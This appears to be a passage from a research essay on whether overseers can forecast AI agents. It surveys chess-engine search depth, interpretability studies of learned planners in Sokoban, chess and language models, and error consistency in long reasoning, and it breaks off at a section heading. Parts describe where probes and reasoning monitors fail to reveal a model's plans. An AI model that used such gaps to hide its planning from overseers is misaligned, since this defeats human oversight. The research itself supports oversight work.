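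The last row is more informative about computing power. A forecaster that searches nine half-moves ahead predicts a program searching to depth 15 quite well. It is right less than half the time about a program searching to depth 1, although it has far more computation than it needs to repeat that search. It goes wrong because it predicts that the other program will choose the move found by the forecaster's own deeper search. It could be right every time if it were given the other program's depth and searched only that far, so in this case extra computation helps the overseer only if she also knows the agent's limit.

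### What the reversal leaves out

Instead of assuming that Stockfish shares her taste, an overseer could study its games and learn its habits, and a shallow search should make this much easier. At a depth of 1, the program mostly compares the positions that its own legal moves lead to, often about 30. If she knew its rules for judging positions, she could score them by hand, though she might have to follow some captures that the program searches more deeply. She could never do this at a depth of 15. The matching data apply to an overseer who hasn't tried to learn how the program works.

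A single guess also doesn't show how surprised the overseer is when she is wrong. Suppose she gives her own move a probability of 40 per cent and is right that often. If she has no idea what else the engine might do and spreads the remaining 60 per cent evenly over 29 other moves, her average probability score is about 2.69. If she can name three equally common alternatives that cover every other case, it is about 1.33. Her hit rate is the same, but she is much better prepared in the second case. Cutting the engine's depth might move her in either direction between these cases without changing how often her first guess is right.

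Leela and Maia matched people's moves more often when the best move was much better than the second best, partly because the best move is then often obvious, such as recapturing a piece. Stockfish's moves are probably also easier for a person to forecast in such positions. The test positions came from games between people, and a game against a shallow engine might lead to stranger ones.

All these figures are for action forecasts. Greater depth could have the opposite effect on outcome forecasts, making them easier, because a deeper engine is more likely to beat her. Vinge's principle would lead us to expect this combination.

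### Adding search to a program that imitates people

Maia got worse at predicting people when it searched, but the accuracy of a later program, Allie, hardly changed. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained Allie on 91 million fast games from Lichess to predict a player's next move, how long the player would think about it, and who would win. On 884,049 test positions, the move to which Allie gave the highest probability matched the human move 55.7 per cent of the time, compared with 51.6 per cent for Maia.

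Zhang and colleagues then added a tree search in two ways. One version ran 50 simulations for every move. The other averaged 50 per move but ran more in positions where Allie predicted a person would think longer. Both matched 55.9 per cent of human moves, only 0.2 percentage points more than without search.

Search had a much larger effect on how well Allie played. In online games against opponents rated around 2500, the version without search played at a level of about 2136, and the version that varied its search played at 2528. Search therefore added nearly 400 rating points, with almost no change on average in how closely Allie's moves resembled people's. It did improve the match with players rated 2300 or above, so an expert overseer might find the searching version slightly easier to forecast, while a weaker player would see little change.

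If we reverse these figures too, an overseer would correctly predict Allie's most probable move more than half the time, with or without search. In live games, the version without search picked its moves at random according to the probabilities it had learned, so she would be right less often. The test sets also differ from those that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used for Stockfish. Even so, training a chess program on human games seems to make its moves much more familiar than limiting its search depth does.

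One of Allie's opponents wrote afterwards that it made "human mistakes", but called the mistakes of Stockfish's weakest level absurd. This is only one person's impression, and the players knew they were facing a program. But if shallow engines tend to make mistakes that people would never consider, an overseer will give those moves very low probabilities, and her probability score will worsen more than her hit rate.

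Allie also reverses the pattern Yudkowsky described for Deep Blue, whose moves were hard to predict but whose victory was not. Zhang and colleagues wanted Allie to match each opponent's skill, and the version that varied its search came within 49 rating points on average. An observer would have a fair chance of guessing Allie's next move but could predict the winner little better than chance.

### Teaching people to find a strong program's moves

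One could teach people how a program plays instead of weakening it until they can foresee its moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero and four grandmasters, all rated above 2600. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that corresponded to the ideas behind its plans. They kept those that another AI system could learn to use and that contained something missing from human games, then collected chess positions in which each idea mattered.

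The grandmasters first tried to solve a set of these positions. They then saw the moves AlphaZero would have made, along with part of its search, and finally they tried new positions based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

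These percentages come from very few positions. Three of the grandmasters had 12 positions in each test. The fourth had 16 and got only one more right after the teaching. Together, the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. There was no untaught group, so we can't tell how much they would have improved through practice alone. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some positions may have been harder than others.

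In one position, AlphaZero moved its bishop to attack a knight and retreated it to a more natural square only after the opponent had pushed a pawn. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to that square, and so would have correctly forecast where it ended up but not the move that came first. The extra move mattered because the advanced pawn weakened the opponent's king. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the idea "clever". The same player found AlphaZero's move in none of the first four positions based on this idea, but in two of the four new positions.

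The grandmasters had to find the best move rather than predict AlphaZero's, so their scores probably understate how well they could foresee its play. In the final test they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as wrong. A forecaster who considered the right move and rejected it would still have given it some probability. The results suggest that people can get better at foreseeing what a program will do without any reduction in its search, although these were some of the best players in the world and they still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves.

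### People forecasting artificial agents

A few experiments have directly asked people to anticipate artificial agents. In *The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014), people played hide-and-seek against computer opponents. In each of 60 rounds, the opponent hid in one of two places and the person had 1.3 seconds to guess which. The simplest learning opponent tracked the person's recent guesses to predict the next one and tried to avoid it. A more sophisticated opponent assumed that the person was tracking it in the same way, and chose its hiding place accordingly. The most sophisticated allowed that the person might be reasoning like either of the other two.

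The 26 people in the analysis did worse as their opponents became more sophisticated. In simulations, the accuracy of a simple statistical model that predicted an agent's choices from both sides' recent moves also fell, from 86 to 72 per cent, as the agents' depth of reasoning rose. Depth here means how many layers of "I think that you think" an agent works through, not how many steps ahead it searches. The results therefore suggest that agents with shallower reasoning of this kind are easier to predict, but they don't directly test the effect of less search. The opponents were also trying to be unpredictable, unlike most agents.

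Devaine and colleagues also changed how they described the game. People who thought they were looking for another player guessed right in about 31 of 60 rounds on average, compared with 29 for people who thought they were choosing between slot machines, though both groups faced the same programs. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it gives some experimental support to Dennett's intentional stance, the idea that people can predict a system by attributing goals and beliefs to it.

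In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025), people watched an agent for 20 steps and then forecast its next five actions. The agents moved around a grid with walls and coloured blocks, and didn't try to avoid prediction. Each followed one of ten scripts. Three scripts used A* search to plan a route, for example to carry a green block to a corner. The other seven used simpler rules, such as going up until the agent hit a wall and then going down.

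Jha and colleagues compared people with a forecasting program that writes short computer programs to explain what it has seen and gives more weight to those that fit best. Its forecasts of the scripted agents were not significantly worse than people's. People tended to forecast better than the program when an agent was pursuing a goal, and worse when the agent repeated a pattern, though this doesn't explain all the differences between them. This fits the idea that people forecast by inferring an agent's goal. It doesn't show that people find planning agents easier to forecast than simple ones, because their advantage is measured relative to the program.

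The scripts come close to the comparison an overseer would want, since some agents searched a whole route and others hardly looked ahead, but the agents also had different goals. One patrolled the edge of the grid by following the wall. Another planned its patrol with A*, but acted as if touching coloured blocks carried a penalty, so it kept leaving the edge to avoid them. If people predicted the second agent less well, the reason might be its search or the penalty they didn't know about. Fisac and colleagues had 200 people predict a robot's route, but they changed what the robot was trying to achieve, not how far it searched.

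### Feeling able to predict

Overseers may decide how closely to watch an agent partly by how predictable it seems. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a questionnaire to measure this impression. People rate six statements, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", from 1 to 7, and their score is the average.

The researchers then tested whether the feeling was accurate. They showed 200 people 20 decisions by a simple program that classes restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for their words. The program makes systematic mistakes, such as classing "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants had to predict its answers for new sentences before they filled in the questionnaire. Some saw explanations of which words had influenced each decision, and some saw a version of these explanations with random noise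 added.

People's sense of how predictable the program was had almost no linear correlation with how often they predicted it correctly (0.05, where 1 would be perfect). In a more flexible statistical model, however, people who felt more able to predict it were moderately more accurate. Noise made their predictions worse without making the program feel less predictable. The format of the explanations affected how predictable the program felt, but not how accurately people predicted it. People who trusted the program more predicted it less accurately.

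This program doesn't plan, so the results may not apply to agents that do. Still, the results suggest that an overseer might not notice if a change in an agent's search depth made it harder to forecast. A developer who asked only whether a shallower agent felt more predictable could be misled.

### An experiment that would vary depth

No published experiment seems to have set an agent's search depth at several levels and scored people's forecasts at each one. Stockfish would be a convenient agent for such a test. Players with a wide range of ratings could look at positions from games it played at depths of 1, 5, 9 and 15, and divide 100 points among the moves they thought it might make. This would give both a hit rate and a probability score. Only half the players would know the depth, but all of them would see Stockfish's actual move after each forecast so they could learn from it. They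 could also forecast who would win each game, and fill in Schuff and colleagues' questionnaire at the end.

The experiment would need about 2,700 independent forecasts at each depth to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference like the one between depths of 1 and 5 in the matching data, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A hundred players could provide these if each made 27 forecasts at each of the four depths, or 108 in all. Detecting the smaller difference between depths of 1 and 15 would take about 9,400 forecasts per depth.

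If short horizons help on their own, players should forecast better at a depth of 1 even when they don't know the depth. If only players who know the depth or have had time to learn improve, an overseer would have to know or measure the limit before it could help her. The view that foresight depends on who can compute more would gain support if the benefit appears only when players have time to work through the program's search. If players who are good at finding the best move forecast better at a depth of 15, that would support the view that rationality makes an agent foreseeable. Researchers could also include a program like Maia, adjusted to play as well as a shallow version of Stockfish, to see whether familiar moves make a program easier to forecast than a shallow search does.

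## Do learned planners have a depth or budget an overseer can know?

A researcher can set Stockfish's search depth by changing one number. Nobody sets such a number for a learned planner, because it acquires its way of planning during training, and the people who train it may not know that it plans at all. An overseer might still hope to measure its limits, but the methods for doing so usually make some or all of these assumptions:

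1. The overseer knows which search procedure the agent uses.
2. The agent's planning depth is a number of steps, which is either fixed or varies in a regular way.
3. The agent can't give itself more time to compute.
4. The agent keeps to a plan until the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, for example, an agent runs a noisy A* search with a randomly drawn budget and then follows the resulting plan. Researchers have since looked inside several trained networks, and their findings conflict with all four assumptions.

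### A network that learned to plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. It can't pull boxes, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, in 2019. The most closely studied version has three layers and runs through them three times before each action, so it performs nine layers of computation per step. Each pass is called an internal tick. The network also carries memory from one step to the next. Its designers gave it no search procedure and no model of how boxes move. It learns by trial and error, from rewards for getting boxes onto targets and a small penalty for every step.

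The DRC solves more levels if researchers make it wait a few steps before it acts, as one would expect of an agent that plans. But complicated habits might produce the same improvement, so Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for a plan inside the network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

### Reading the plan

The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer. Bush and colleagues guessed that the network might record its plan square by square. They trained probes to predict two things from a square's 32 numbers: whether the agent will step onto that square again, and if so, from which direction; and whether it will push a box off that square, and if so, in which direction. They trained the probes on 3,000 runs and tested them on 1,000 runs in other levels.

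The agent never returns to most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines two things: how many of the probe's answers of a given kind are correct, and how many of the true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. The table gives averages over five possible answers (the four directions and "never"), with a range for the network's three layers:

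| What the probe predicts | From the network's activity | From the board alone |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's next step onto the square | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.23 |
| The next box push off the square | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.25 |

The comparison is a little unfair, because one square of the board gives a probe almost no information. When Bush and colleagues gave both kinds of probe the eight surrounding squares too, the scores from the board alone rose to 0.46 and 0.52, still far below the scores from the network's activity, which rose to about 0.89 and 0.94.

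The decoded plans also change while the network computes. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down into a corridor, along the shortest route to a target. By blocking the corridor, the box would have kept the agent from reaching the side it needed to push from. Within a few ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that worked. In another level, the agent planned to push two boxes to the same target, then found a different target for one of them.

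Nothing on the board had changed to prompt these revisions. An overseer who assumed that the agent keeps a plan until something unexpected happens would be wrong about the DRC, at least early in a level. But Bush and colleagues designed these levels to make plans easy to see, so she can't infer from these examples how often the agent changes its plan in ordinary play.

### Changing the plan

A probe may pick up information that the network stores but doesn't use. To check whether the network used it, Bush and colleagues altered the network's activity and watched what the agent did. They built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one.

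Depending on which layer was altered, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases. When the choice was between two routes for a box, the intervention worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases. Random changes of similar size worked in only 28 to 34 per cent of cases for the agent's route and 4 to 32 per cent for the box's.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on difficult levels from a standard collection. Changing the recorded direction of a box redirected it 49 per cent of the time on average. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that didn't get the box stuck, the success rate was 83 per cent. Changing the recorded direction of the agent's own steps worked only 7 per cent of the time, even though a probe could predict those steps fairly well (F1 score of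 0.72).

An overseer could therefore have a probe that forecasts the agent's steps without knowing what determines them. The probe might fail in new conditions if what it reads were no longer linked to what determines the steps. She also couldn't count on a single intervention to keep the agent on a worse plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped intervening, the agent in most cases worked out a better plan and followed it.

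### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the DRC, found that an overseer may not need probes to read the plan. Each of the 32 numbers for a square belongs to a channel that covers the whole board, and the network's three layers have 96 channels in total. The researchers inspected all 96 and identified 59 that record planned movements. For example, a high value for a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

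Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels the agent solved by 58 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the other 37 channels. Some path channels record moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others record later ones. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

Suppose a box has to travel ten squares to the right to reach a target. The network first marks "push right" beside the box and beside the target. Some of its learned weights then extend each mark one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two meet. If a route runs into a wall, the network puts a negative value there. The same weights carry this value back along the route, erasing its last few steps so that another route can replace it. Where two routes conflict, the stronger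 one suppresses the weaker.

It's hard to say what planning depth such an agent has, because its limits don't correspond to a number of steps from the present. A chess program that looks three half-moves ahead has considered the first, second and third, but the DRC may have chosen the last push of a route before the middle ones. An overseer might then be able to forecast which target a box will reach before she can forecast its route.

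Researchers also disagree about whether the DRC searches. Bush and colleagues think its method strongly resembles a parallel search from boxes and targets. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value, because they found no record of a plan's value in the network. This is partly a disagreement about what counts as search. But Taufeeque and colleagues also found no correlation between how long the DRC needed to think about a level and how many states an A* search examined to solve it. An overseer who modelled the DRC as a limited A* planner would therefore misjudge which levels are hard for it. This is a problem for any method of estimating a budget that requires her to run the agent's own algorithm, including latent inference budgets.

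### A limit that more time doesn't remove

Taufeeque and colleagues found one clear limit in the DRC. In 2024 they replaced its final stage so that it could play on larger boards than it was trained on, then tested it on long but simple zigzag levels. It solved every level up to 15 squares wide and failed every level of 16 or more, however much computation they allowed it.

The later study suggests that the limit of 15 squares comes from how well the network can sustain a long route in its memory. When the researchers multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend routes, the agent kept longer routes stable and solved a level 40 squares wide. An overseer who assumed that the network ran out of time would have expected extra thinking steps to help. She could have found the limit by testing the agent, but she couldn't have learned from testing alone that a small change to the weights could raise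 it so far.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The DRC always performs nine layers of computation per step, but an overseer can't infer its whole budget from that figure, because the network keeps its memory between steps and can postpone an important decision by moving about without touching a box. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle, even though every step carries a penalty. They recorded 13,702 such circles in levels of medium difficulty, most of them starting within the first five steps.

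Several of their experiments suggest that the agent gains time to plan this way:

- When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start of a level, about 75 per cent of the early circles disappeared.
- When the agent was about to walk in a circle and they made it wait for the same number of steps instead, it usually went on as it would have done after the circle. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it took the same path for 30 steps or more.
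- They trained new versions of the agent that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often these agents stood still instead of circling, while the total time they spent on the two stayed about the same.

The F1 score of the plan that the probe decoded also rose faster while the agent was circling, by about 0.010 per step compared with 0.006 at comparable moments in runs where it wasn't circling. The score was lower when a circle began, at 0.51 compared with 0.68 at the same point in the other runs.

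Training rewarded this habit because a hasty push can ruin a level. In levels that the agent solved only with six extra thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. So the agent partly sets its own budget, and an overseer forecasting its next few steps also has to forecast whether it will stall. If she sees the agent walk in a circle early in a level, she should have less confidence in whatever plan she has decoded.

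### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the neural network of the chess program Leela without its usual tree search. The network takes in a position, passes it through 15 layers once and gives a probability for every legal move. It carries no memory from one move to the next and can't compute for longer on a harder position, so if any learned planner has a fixed depth, this one should.

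The researchers used about 22,000 puzzles that the network solves but weaker networks find difficult. They changed each position slightly so that the winning move no longer worked. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced its activity at one square with its activity at the same square in the changed position. If the network lost confidence in the winning move, it must have been using information stored at that square. The square the player would move to next, after the opponent's reply, mattered unusually often. Jenner and colleagues concluded that some form of look-ahead plays an important part in many tactically complex positions, but they didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play.

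In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) followed the same lines of play further and found signs that the network uses information about the fifth and even the seventh move, counting both players' moves. The seventh seems to be close to the network's limit, since a probe identified that move's square with low accuracy, though still higher than on an untrained network.

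How far the network looks ahead also depends on the position. In some five-move puzzles, the opponent captures the piece that the player has just moved, and the player then moves to a different square. In these puzzles, the square of the fifth move strongly affected the network's choice. It had hardly any effect in puzzles where the opponent moved to a new square and the player captured there. The network has the same 15 layers in both cases, so an overseer can't tell from the number of layers how far ahead it will look.

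Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two good lines of play. Disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often led the network to choose the other, which suggests that it considers more than one. An overseer who decoded only one line might therefore see one the network does not end up playing.

Even when a network has worked out a line correctly, it might not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the look-ahead tests on puzzles whose solutions a chess network "forgets", to find out whether the look-ahead itself fails there. It finds that the network's learned preferences for certain moves can override its look-ahead. An overseer who found the winning move inside such a network would still need to determine whether the network would play it.

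All these studies used positions with a clear solution that is hard to find without looking ahead. They show that a network can look ahead in a single pass, but not how much it looks ahead in ordinary games, where simpler rules of thumb might be enough.

### Planning and improvising in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It might plan by choosing a later word first and then fitting the words before it, or it might improvise and choose the later word only when it gets there. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it".

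Researchers found that the model had activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" before it wrote any of the second line. The line normally ended with "rabbit", but when they suppressed the activity for that word, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". An overseer who could read this activity would have known the line's likely last word before she could have known the words leading up to it.

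Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this experiment into a general test. They use a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. A feature counts as part of a plan if it meets two conditions. It must point towards a token the model hasn't written yet, and suppressing it must change the next token, change at least one token on the way, and keep the later token from appearing.

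Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, completed the same couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". This rhymes just as well, but no feature met both conditions. The features for "habit" affected the text only when the model reached the last word. Two models can therefore complete the same task equally well even though only one has a plan that an overseer could read in advance.

Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B solves. They classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, but could not classify the other 36 as either. One planned task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Just before writing a comma, the model was already preparing the "1" that would select the second element eight tokens later. When they suppressed the feature for "1", the model closed the bracket and left the list in the wrong order. The researchers found no clear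 rule for when the model plans, and it sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

An overseer couldn't assign Gemma-2-2B a single planning depth, even for one kind of task. Its plans were also much shorter than those she would worry about in an agent that runs commands for hours. The model is tiny by present standards, and Nainani and colleagues wanted to test whether larger models plan more.

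They also compared it with an earlier version that had not yet learned to follow instructions, which solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On one task, the earlier version was preparing two formulas at once and wrote the wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the wrong plan, it wrote the right formula. Someone who had found only the correct plan would have wrongly predicted that the model would write the right formula.

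### Why the number of layers doesn't cap depth

Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, and every token it writes takes one pass through them. If a layer can carry out one step of a problem, the model can't complete 100 steps in a single pass when each step depends on the one before. Its depth is therefore limited to 26 such steps when it has to answer at once.

That limit disappears once the model can write down intermediate results. It might do 20 steps, write the result, read it back and do the next 20, reaching the answer after five passes. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can pass a calculation through as many as 26,000 layers in sequence.

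The three kinds of network differ in how they can get more computation:

| Network | Layers in sequence | How it can get more |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's network without tree search | 15 per move | It can't |
| DRC | 9 per step | It keeps its memory and can delay important pushes |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 per token | It can write out its reasoning |

A developer can still limit how many tokens a model writes before it acts, but an overseer can't learn from this limit, or from any search budget, how far ahead the model looks.

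An overseer can read at least some of a model's planning in its written reasoning, without a probe. But written reasoning can overstate how far ahead a model looks when choosing a move, as it did for Chen and colleagues' models. In September 2026, OpenAI also reported that written reasoning had become less informative to the monitors that read it.

### How good a forecast a decoded plan makes

An F1 score for single squares doesn't measure how well an overseer could forecast the agent's next actions. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested such forecasts directly in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained four kinds of agent to play Sokoban, then trained a separate network to forecast each agent's next five actions. A forecast counted as correct only if all five actions were right.

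For MuZero, which builds an explicit search tree, the forecaster was right 40 per cent of the time when it saw only the board and the agent's current action, and 87 per cent when it also saw the line that MuZero had explored most often. If errors are independent, its accuracy for a single action rose from about 83 to 97 per cent. Thinker, an agent that learns how to use a model of the game, became easier to forecast by a similar amount.

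Using the DRC's internal activity improved forecasts of its actions only moderately. Forecasts for IMPALA, an agent that doesn't seem to plan, improved only moderately in the same way, so the improvement doesn't show that the forecaster was reading a plan. The activity may just have represented the board in a form that was easier to use.

This result need not conflict with the high scores that Bush and colleagues reported, because their probes predicted where boxes would go but not when. When they trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, those probes did only slightly better than probes given just the board. A decoded plan can therefore be a good forecast of outcomes but a poor forecast of actions. For example, it may show routes for four boxes without showing which box the agent will push first.

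Once the plan had formed, Taufeeque and colleagues' probe correctly predicted more than 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead. At 90 per cent accuracy, an overseer would have only about a 12 per cent chance of predicting 20 box moves without a mistake if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because moves along the same route tend to be right or wrong together.

The DRC's decoded plan is least reliable at the start of a level, when a wrong push can do lasting damage. Bush and colleagues found that the plan matched the agent's later behaviour better if they made the agent wait for five steps before acting. The wait also makes the agent more capable. An overseer who can wait may therefore gain from giving the DRC more time to compute, contrary to what supporters of tighter limits would expect.

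### What the plan leaves out

Chung and colleagues also coloured one empty square blue, which had no effect on the reward, and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within the next five steps. Using the internal activity of the DRC and IMPALA didn't improve these predictions, probably because the networks had learned to ignore the colour.

Overseers often want to know about this kind of event. If an agent has never had a reason to track a harm, its plan may contain no trace of that harm even when the plan will cause it. MuZero and Thinker did better here because the researchers had trained the agents' models of the game to reproduce the whole board, including details that didn't affect the reward.

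An overseer with a good enough model of the agent's surroundings can avoid this problem by running a copy of the agent. Chung and colleagues let the DRC and IMPALA act for five steps in a learned simulation of the game and gave the result to the forecaster. The forecaster then predicted actions and visits to the blue square better than it had from the explicit planners' plans.

They then made the simulation worse by using a smaller model, replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, or displaying the agent up to one square away from its true position. This generally hurt action forecasts based on simulation more than those based on an explicit planner's plan. Neither method was consistently better at forecasting visits to the blue square. An overseer with an accurate simulator can therefore forecast the DRC well without understanding how it plans, but she may not have such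 a simulator outside a simple game.

### What the overseer has to know beforehand

Bush and colleagues found the DRC's plan because they guessed how the network would store it. Each square in Sokoban affects only its neighbours, so they reasoned that the network might store a plan as directions for individual squares. If they had looked only for a list of future actions, they might have concluded that the network had no plan. A failed probe therefore gives an overseer only weak evidence that an agent has no plan, because the plan may be stored in a form that nobody has tested for.

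The overseer also needs a record of what the agent did after each moment she wants to learn from. Bush and colleagues' training set contained about 107,000 steps. That much data is easy to collect in a game, but she would have much less evidence about rare and harmful actions. The 2025 study by Taufeeque and colleagues relied less on guesswork because they looked at every channel, and they found similar channels in four other networks that they had trained separately. But they couldn't explain 21 of the DRC's 96 channels, even though it has only 1.29 million parameters.

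Nainani and colleagues' test for language models doesn't require a new probe for each task, but it does require the finished text, because researchers must know which token the model wrote before they can look for earlier signs of it. The test can show afterwards that the model was planning, but it can't yet warn anyone about what the model will write. Nainani and colleagues suggest that an overseer could instead watch for features that point to words missing from the prompt. The overseer would then see every word the model was considering, including those it would later drop.

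## Does longer deliberation make behaviour more consistent?

If an agent always does the same thing on the same task, an overseer can predict its next run from its last one. More computation usually makes a programmed search more consistent in this sense. Search pathology aside, a chess program may switch between moves early in its search, but it tends to settle on one given enough time.

A language model that writes out its reasoning might become less consistent the longer it reasons. It picks each word partly at random, and each word affects the ones that follow, so two runs with identical instructions can diverge. Suppose a run has a 2 per cent chance in each paragraph of permanently leaving its usual course. The chance that it is still on course is 82 per cent after ten paragraphs, but only 13 per cent after 100. However, the model might also use the extra paragraphs to find and correct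 its mistakes, which could make longer runs more alike.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models tend to fail by making the same mistake every time or by doing something different on each attempt. They ran models many times on the same questions and split the error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

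Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence ranges from 0, where the model makes the same error in every run, to 1, where its errors have no consistent part.

To average multiple-choice answers, one can write each answer as a row of numbers, with a 1 for the option the model picked and a 0 for every other option, and then measure squared distances. Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. Three imaginary models might do as follows:

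| Model | Answers A, B, C, D | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Best hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10%, 90%, 0%, 0% | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 2 | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 70% |
| 3 | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.059 | 0.98 | 97% |

The last column shows how often an overseer would be right if she always forecast the model's most common answer. The second model has a third as much error as the first, but its error-incoherence is eight times as high. It is also harder to forecast, because the first model nearly always makes the same mistake. The third model has the highest error-incoherence but is the easiest to forecast, since it hardly ever makes a mistake. An overseer therefore can't use error-incoherence as a general score for unpredictability, because it describes only what kind of errors to expect when there are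 any.

The measure also depends on accuracy. If a question has two options and the model is right with probability *p*, the error is 2(1 − *p*) and the variance is 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the error-incoherence is *p*. On any such question, it therefore rises whenever the model gets more accurate. Hägele and colleagues mostly used a version with logarithms of probabilities instead of squared distances, but found similar patterns with both.

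### Longer runs have more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered difficult science questions (the GPQA benchmark), general knowledge questions (MMLU), and safety questions, such as whether they would accept changes to their goals. They also worked as agents on SWE-bench, where they had to fix problems in real software and automatic tests checked the result.

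The researchers collected at least 30 samples per question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and ran the model three times with each. Some of the variance may therefore come from differences between prompts, and an overseer who knows which prompt her agent will get might see less variance. For SWE-bench, they ran each of 500 tasks 30 times and compared which tests the code passed. This measures variation in outcomes rather than actions, since an agent that wrote different code each time but always passed the same tests would have a variance of zero.

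In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average. The slope varied between models. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose fastest as it took more actions, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less. Error-incoherence rose in almost the same way for all sizes of Qwen3, although the larger models were more accurate.

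A model probably reasons for longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone could explain this pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues split each question's runs at their median length. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence on both GPQA and SWE-bench, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

In an invented example, a model gives the correct answer, A, in 60 per cent of both its short and its long runs. In the other short runs it always answers B, while in the other long runs it answers B, C and D equally often. Its error-incoherence, in the squared version, is 0.60 for the short runs and 0.73 for the long ones. An overseer who always forecasts A is right 60 per cent of the time for both. But if she knows all these frequencies and uses them as her probabilities, her average probability score worsens from 0.67 for the short runs to 1.11 for the long ones,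 because the wrong answers in the long runs are harder to predict.

Some of the safety questions were open-ended, so they had no correct answer from which to measure bias. The researchers converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how much these lists varied. The variation also grew with reasoning length. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response in nearly every run.

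### Larger models

A larger model isn't always more consistent in its errors. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easiest group, but on the hardest group it stayed the same or rose with size. The researchers call this last trend noisy. Bias and variance both fell with size, but on the hardest questions bias fell faster, so a larger share of the remaining error was inconsistent.

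The effect of size was clearer in an artificial task, for which the researchers trained small networks (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Each network took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps, and as network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpret this as the networks learning the right goal sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over a long sequence.

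However, the networks always took the step they rated most probable, so a network would follow the same path every time it started from the same point. The variance in this task is between different starting points. After seeing one run from a given point, an overseer could perfectly forecast the network's path from that point.

The paper also includes an earlier survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The ones that the first group considered more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence with the second group. The survey is evidence about people's impressions, not about how consistently any of the 60 behave.

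### Why a larger allowance has the opposite effect

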